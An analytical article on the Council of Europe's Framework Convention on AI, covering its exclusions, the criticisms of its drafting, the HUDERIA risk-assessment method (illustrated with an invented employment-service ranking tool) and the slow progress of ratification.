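States may choose not to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights, and democratic institutions. An intelligence agency could therefore use AI for surveillance without meeting the treaty's transparency requirements, though in Europe it would still have to comply with the European Convention on Human Rights.

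The treaty also excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would probably cover a trial of facial recognition on a public street, but generally not the training of a model in a laboratory. CAHAI had suggested considering bans even on researching and developing certain systems with unacceptable risks. The final text offers little protection against dangers that arise before a system's release, unless they come from testing.

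### Criticisms and replies

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sat in the EU's delegation and was among the critics of the draft during the negotiations. In a statement for the last negotiating session, it said that it had supported the aim of a binding treaty "from the very beginning" (EDPS, 2024). It was also concerned that the draft might not provide a strong and effective legal framework, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published EDPS Statement regarding Plenary Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

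In a joint statement of July 2023, civil-society groups objected to their exclusion from the drafting and to the weakening of safeguards, which they linked to the involvement of countries such as the United States. Stoyanova agrees that protection weakened during the negotiations, but could not document the influence of individual states. In April 2025 the secretariat confirmed that records of the states' positions were not public.

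The European Data Protection Supervisor was disappointed with the finished text, as Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor disappointed with Council of Europe’s Framework Convention* reported, and Europe's network of national human-rights institutions also raised concerns. In 2019, before there was any draft, the Council of Europe's own Commissioner for Human Rights, Dunja Mijatović, had recommended independent oversight of AI in both public bodies and private companies. The treaty falls short of this because, although it requires independent oversight of compliance, it lets states choose how far its rules apply to companies.

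When CAI completed the text, Secretary General Marija Pejčinović Burić defended it in a statement published by the Council of Europe, saying that it struck "the right regulatory balance" because governments, experts, industry and civil society had all contributed. This does not answer the complaint about access, since people can comment without influencing the result. The feasibility study makes a stronger, practical argument that a demanding treaty few states join might protect fewer people than a modest one that many accept.

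Stoyanova also defends the Convention's lack of fixed risk levels. The EU's AI Act has a high-risk category, but it exempts some systems in sensitive areas, such as asylum, if they only perform a "narrow procedural task" or do preparatory work for a human assessment. The Convention avoids arguments over such exemptions by applying its general duties more widely. This is a fair point about coverage, but those duties leave so much to each government that wider coverage may not mean better protection.

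### "Solid and balanced"

Giakoumopoulos told his Paris audience that wide participation in the negotiations was helping to make the final text "solid and balanced". By then he had a good idea of what it would contain. Negotiators at the last session worked from a December 2023 draft that the Council of Europe (2023) had published for the final reading, and most of the major cuts had already happened.

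He was largely right that the treaty is balanced, at least between governments. It combines human-rights duties with room for innovation and for different legal systems, and five of the eleven non-member states on his list have signed it. His description of it as "solid" is harder to defend because many of its duties are vague, although it is legally binding and requires independent oversight.

The wide participation that Giakoumopoulos praised may even have directly weakened the treaty's protections, if the United States pressed for the looser rules on private companies, as critics suspected. The negotiating records might settle this, but the Council of Europe does not release them.

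## Impact assessment and ratification after his departure

When Giakoumopoulos left office, the text of the Convention was final, but no state had signed it. CAI was still drafting HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By late 2026 CAI had finished the general method and part of the detailed guidance, but the Convention was still not in force.

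Much of the preparation for HUDERIA took place during his tenure. CAHAI's policy development group commissioned the original proposal from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. According to *Introducing the HUDERIA* (Pak, 2024), a presentation by a legal adviser to CAI, the institute helped the secretariat with the drafting in 2022 and 2023, and CAI examined a first draft in January 2023. CAI adopted the HUDERIA Methodology, which sets out the general approach, on 28 November 2024, and the Committee of Ministers approved it in February 2025. CAI adopted the first part of the more detailed HUDERIA Model in November 2025, when Esposito was Director General, and the Committee of Ministers approved it in February 2026.

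Giakoumopoulos headed the staff who supported the early drafting, but he has made no known public statement on HUDERIA or on how states should implement the Convention. Others explained the method in public, including Mario Hernández Ramos, who was chairing CAI by May 2025.

### The duty under Article 16

Article 16 of the Convention requires each state to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must consider a system's context and the severity and likelihood of possible harm. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of the people whose rights are at stake and require testing before a system's first use. They must apply throughout a system's life and include monitoring and documentation. States can set lighter requirements where the risks are lower.

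The duty falls on states, which decide what to require of the organisations that build or use AI. Jordi Ascensi Sala, Andorra's delegate to CAI, said in May 2025 that states need a method of assessment but can choose which one, according to the transcript in EuroDIG's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025).

HUDERIA is one such method, but its formal link to the Convention is weak. Pak records that the Committee of Ministers had asked CAI for a method "to support the implementation of the Framework Convention". According to the preface to the detailed guidance in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), however, HUDERIA "is not a means for implementing the Framework Convention", although it has a "facilitative role", and the guidance neither sets minimum standards nor gives examples of best practice. Presumably governments wanted to prevent anyone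 from treating HUDERIA as part of their obligations. As a result, a state that follows it closely cannot be certain that it has complied with Article 16.

### HUDERIA step by step

HUDERIA has four elements: a context-based risk analysis, stakeholder engagement, a risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. Users repeat the process as the system or its surroundings change.

In this invented example, a public employment service has 40,000 job seekers a year and too few training places. It wants a tool that uses past records to predict how likely each person is to find work after a course. The tool would rank people by that likelihood, and caseworkers would offer places from the top of the list down.

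The service begins with the context-based risk analysis, known as COBRA. A team writes down what the tool is for, what data it uses, whom it affects and how much say the caseworkers have. It then looks for risk factors, which are features that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. HUDERIA groups these under the setting in which people will use the system, its design and development, and its deployment:

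- **Setting:** Employers may have avoided hiring women who were returning from parental leave. A tool trained on the resulting records could learn to rank such women low.
- **Design:** A gap in someone's work history can reveal parenthood or illness indirectly, even if the developers remove both from the data.
- **Deployment:** Busy caseworkers may approve the ranking without checking it, so that human oversight exists only on paper.

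The team next checks the tool against a list of 17 areas of concern. Equality, privacy, employment and social protection would be relevant here. The team makes a first estimate of the possible harm and decides how much further work is justified, which may be none for a low-risk system.

At this point the team also considers HUDERIA's "zero questions" about whether to use AI at all. If caseworkers might allocate the places just as well through interviews, with less risk, the service could drop the tool.

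In the next step, stakeholder engagement, the team works out who might be affected, considers what its members' backgrounds could lead them to overlook, and chooses whom to consult and how. Job seekers might tell the team that the service records missed appointments as a lack of motivation, when the real reason is often childcare. The developers would be unlikely to discover this from the data alone. But HUDERIA treats consultation as optional, and as of April 2026 the Council of Europe had not yet produced the detailed guidance for it.

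In the risk and impact assessment, the team examines each possible harm more closely using four variables. The first three make up the harm's severity. The table applies all four to the case of parents returning to work whom the tool ranks too low for a training place.

| Variable | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm is | Loss of training and perhaps of income, with worse effects on single parents |
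| Scope | How many people it affects, and for how long | 600 of 4,000 returning parents each year |
| Reversibility | How far people can return to their earlier position | Partly: a later course helps, but cannot give back months out of work |
| Probability | How likely the harm is | High, if tests on past records show the error and caseworkers follow the ranking |

The team should look at groups separately as well as at the total. If the tool makes the same mistake with 5% of the other 36,000 job seekers, it affects 1,800 of them, three times the number of parents affected. But the error rate among returning parents is 15%, so each of them is three times as likely to be affected. HUDERIA calls the proportion of a group that is affected its "level of exposure".

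HUDERIA has no set formula for combining the four variables. Users can calculate a score, fill in a risk matrix or rely on judgement, so two employment services with the same facts could reach different conclusions. In an undated confidential draft, which the civil-liberties group Statewatch has put online, the Council of Europe secretariat had earlier promised "clear, concrete and objective criteria" for identifying uses with significant risks, and a uniform approach to assessing them.

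The mitigation plan follows an order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position, and compensate them. The service could avoid this harm by not ranking people, or reduce it by removing misleading data and having a second caseworker review low rankings. It could offer the next free places to people it had wrongly ranked, and pay compensation if nothing else would work. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* gives the example of a biased recruitment system, whose users might adjust the algorithm or add human checks. The plan should also state who is responsible for each measure and, where appropriate, how people can seek a remedy.

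The service would review its assessment regularly. A recession could make the old records a poor guide to who finds work, and the supplier might retrain the model. The service might also start using the rankings for something else, such as deciding whose benefits to check, which would call for a new assessment.

### Limits and early use

None of this gives the job seekers in the example an enforceable right. HUDERIA is voluntary, it has no sanctions, and no authority checks the results. The organisation making the assessment will often be the one that wants the system, which gives it a reason to find the risks acceptable. Because users may apply only parts of the method, the service could skip the consultation and still truthfully say it had used HUDERIA.

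The Dutch government kept the risk model of SyRI, its fraud-detection system, secret even from the judges, so it might not have consulted the residents of the neighbourhoods it was checking or published an unfavourable assessment. National law can deal with this weakness by making assessments compulsory and having a regulator check them. The EU's AI Act already requires some assessments, so HUDERIA may be more useful in countries without a similar law.

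The most detailed account of HUDERIA's use comes from Ukraine. Leslie and Klymchuk report in *From Treaty to Practice* that the Ministry of Digital Transformation began a pilot in September 2024, two months before CAI adopted the method. Each participating company had a mentor with a legal focus. The companies tested HUDERIA on products that included video analytics, support for people with autism or people recovering from trauma, career planning, a fitness app, and software for filling in doctors' reports.

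Participants asked for basic training in human rights and for more examples of how to judge the severity of a harm for different groups. They also wanted a tool or guidance for checking compliance with the AI Act at the same time. In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the services in its AI Sandbox, a programme for testing new systems.

These requests suggest that developers will struggle to use HUDERIA without help. The pilot is weaker evidence that the method protects people. David Leslie and Sofia Klymchuk call the feedback "strikingly constructive", but they describe no product that a company changed or abandoned because of its assessment. Neither is an independent observer, because Leslie helped to develop HUDERIA and Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister.

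The Council of Europe has since concentrated on training and expert advice. Its *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* (2025) describes a three-day HUDERIA Academy for about 90 people in Strasbourg in June 2025, followed by a meeting for 20 to 25 technical experts. The organisation's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026) reports that participants at a second expert meeting in February 2026 discussed a planned online tool and the needs of private companies.

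### The ratification count

The United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and seven others signed the Convention when it opened for signature in Vilnius (De La Feld, 2024). Eleven more had signed by June 2026. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). In October 2026 the Treaty Database still showed 21 signatures, only the EU's ratification and no date of entry into force.

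Some websites wrongly describe the Convention as already in force. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) may add to the confusion by calling the EU the treaty's "first Party", since, strictly speaking, a treaty has no parties until it is in force.

The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. On the October figures, four more ratifications are needed, including at least three by member states. The Convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. If all four ratifications arrived in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

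EU countries will not supply the missing ratifications. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) explains that the subject falls within the EU's exclusive powers, so only the EU should join. That rules out 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members. Of the other 19, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have signed, which leaves 15 that could provide the three ratifications.

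Switzerland is one of them. Its government announced in February 2025 that it intended to ratify the treaty, and planned to publish draft legislation for consultation by the end of 2026. Parliament would still have to consider the matter after the consultation. Swiss ratification was also on the agenda of a conference in Zurich in September 2026.

The wait so far is not unusual. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which also needed five ratifications including three by member states, took two years and seven months from opening for signature to entry into force. The 1981 data-protection treaty took more than four and a half years. But even on the fastest timetable, the AI treaty would take as long as the cybercrime convention, and AI has changed a great deal since negotiators finished the text in March 2024.

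### What this means for global protection

Until the Convention enters into force, no state has to carry out the Convention's main obligations. In the meantime, general treaty law requires signatories not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but does not oblige them to assess AI systems or provide remedies. The deadlines for states' reports have not started, and the conference of the parties that would examine those reports does not yet exist. For now, the Council of Europe's new work on AI offers governments and companies mostly voluntary guidance, which Giakoumopoulos had argued was not enough on its own. Existing human-rights treaties and national laws continue to apply.

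The EU's ratification changes little inside the EU, where the AI Act already applies, but it brings the treaty closer to entering into force and may encourage other governments to ratify it.

Entry into force would make the Convention binding, but not necessarily global. Four European states could complete the required number of ratifications without any country from another continent, and they are already bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. The treaty could add more in Canada, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, which have all signed but not ratified it. The Biden administration signed for the United States less than five months before it left office, and later administrations have no duty to ratify. Since Uruguay signed in September 2025, the only new signatories have been Council of Europe members.

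Voting rights could become another difficulty. The Council of the European Union wants the EU to have 27 votes in the conference of the parties, one for each of its member states. If every other party had one vote, the EU would hold 27 of 31 votes with the minimum five parties, and 27 of 47 if all the present signatories ratified. The parties must agree on the voting rules by consensus, but governments outside Europe might see little point in joining a body that the EU could control.

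Jasper Finke, who headed Germany's delegation to CAI, defended the Convention at the May 2025 session as a starting point for further work. Speaking personally, he said the negotiators had settled for abstract principles partly because they had only about a year and a half. According to EuroDIG, he added that national legislators could make the principles more specific once the treaty was in force. This is a reasonable defence of a text written quickly, but states have already taken longer to ratify the treaty than the negotiators had to draft it. Governments could pass more specific laws now, but the Convention does not oblige them to until they ratify it and it enters into force.
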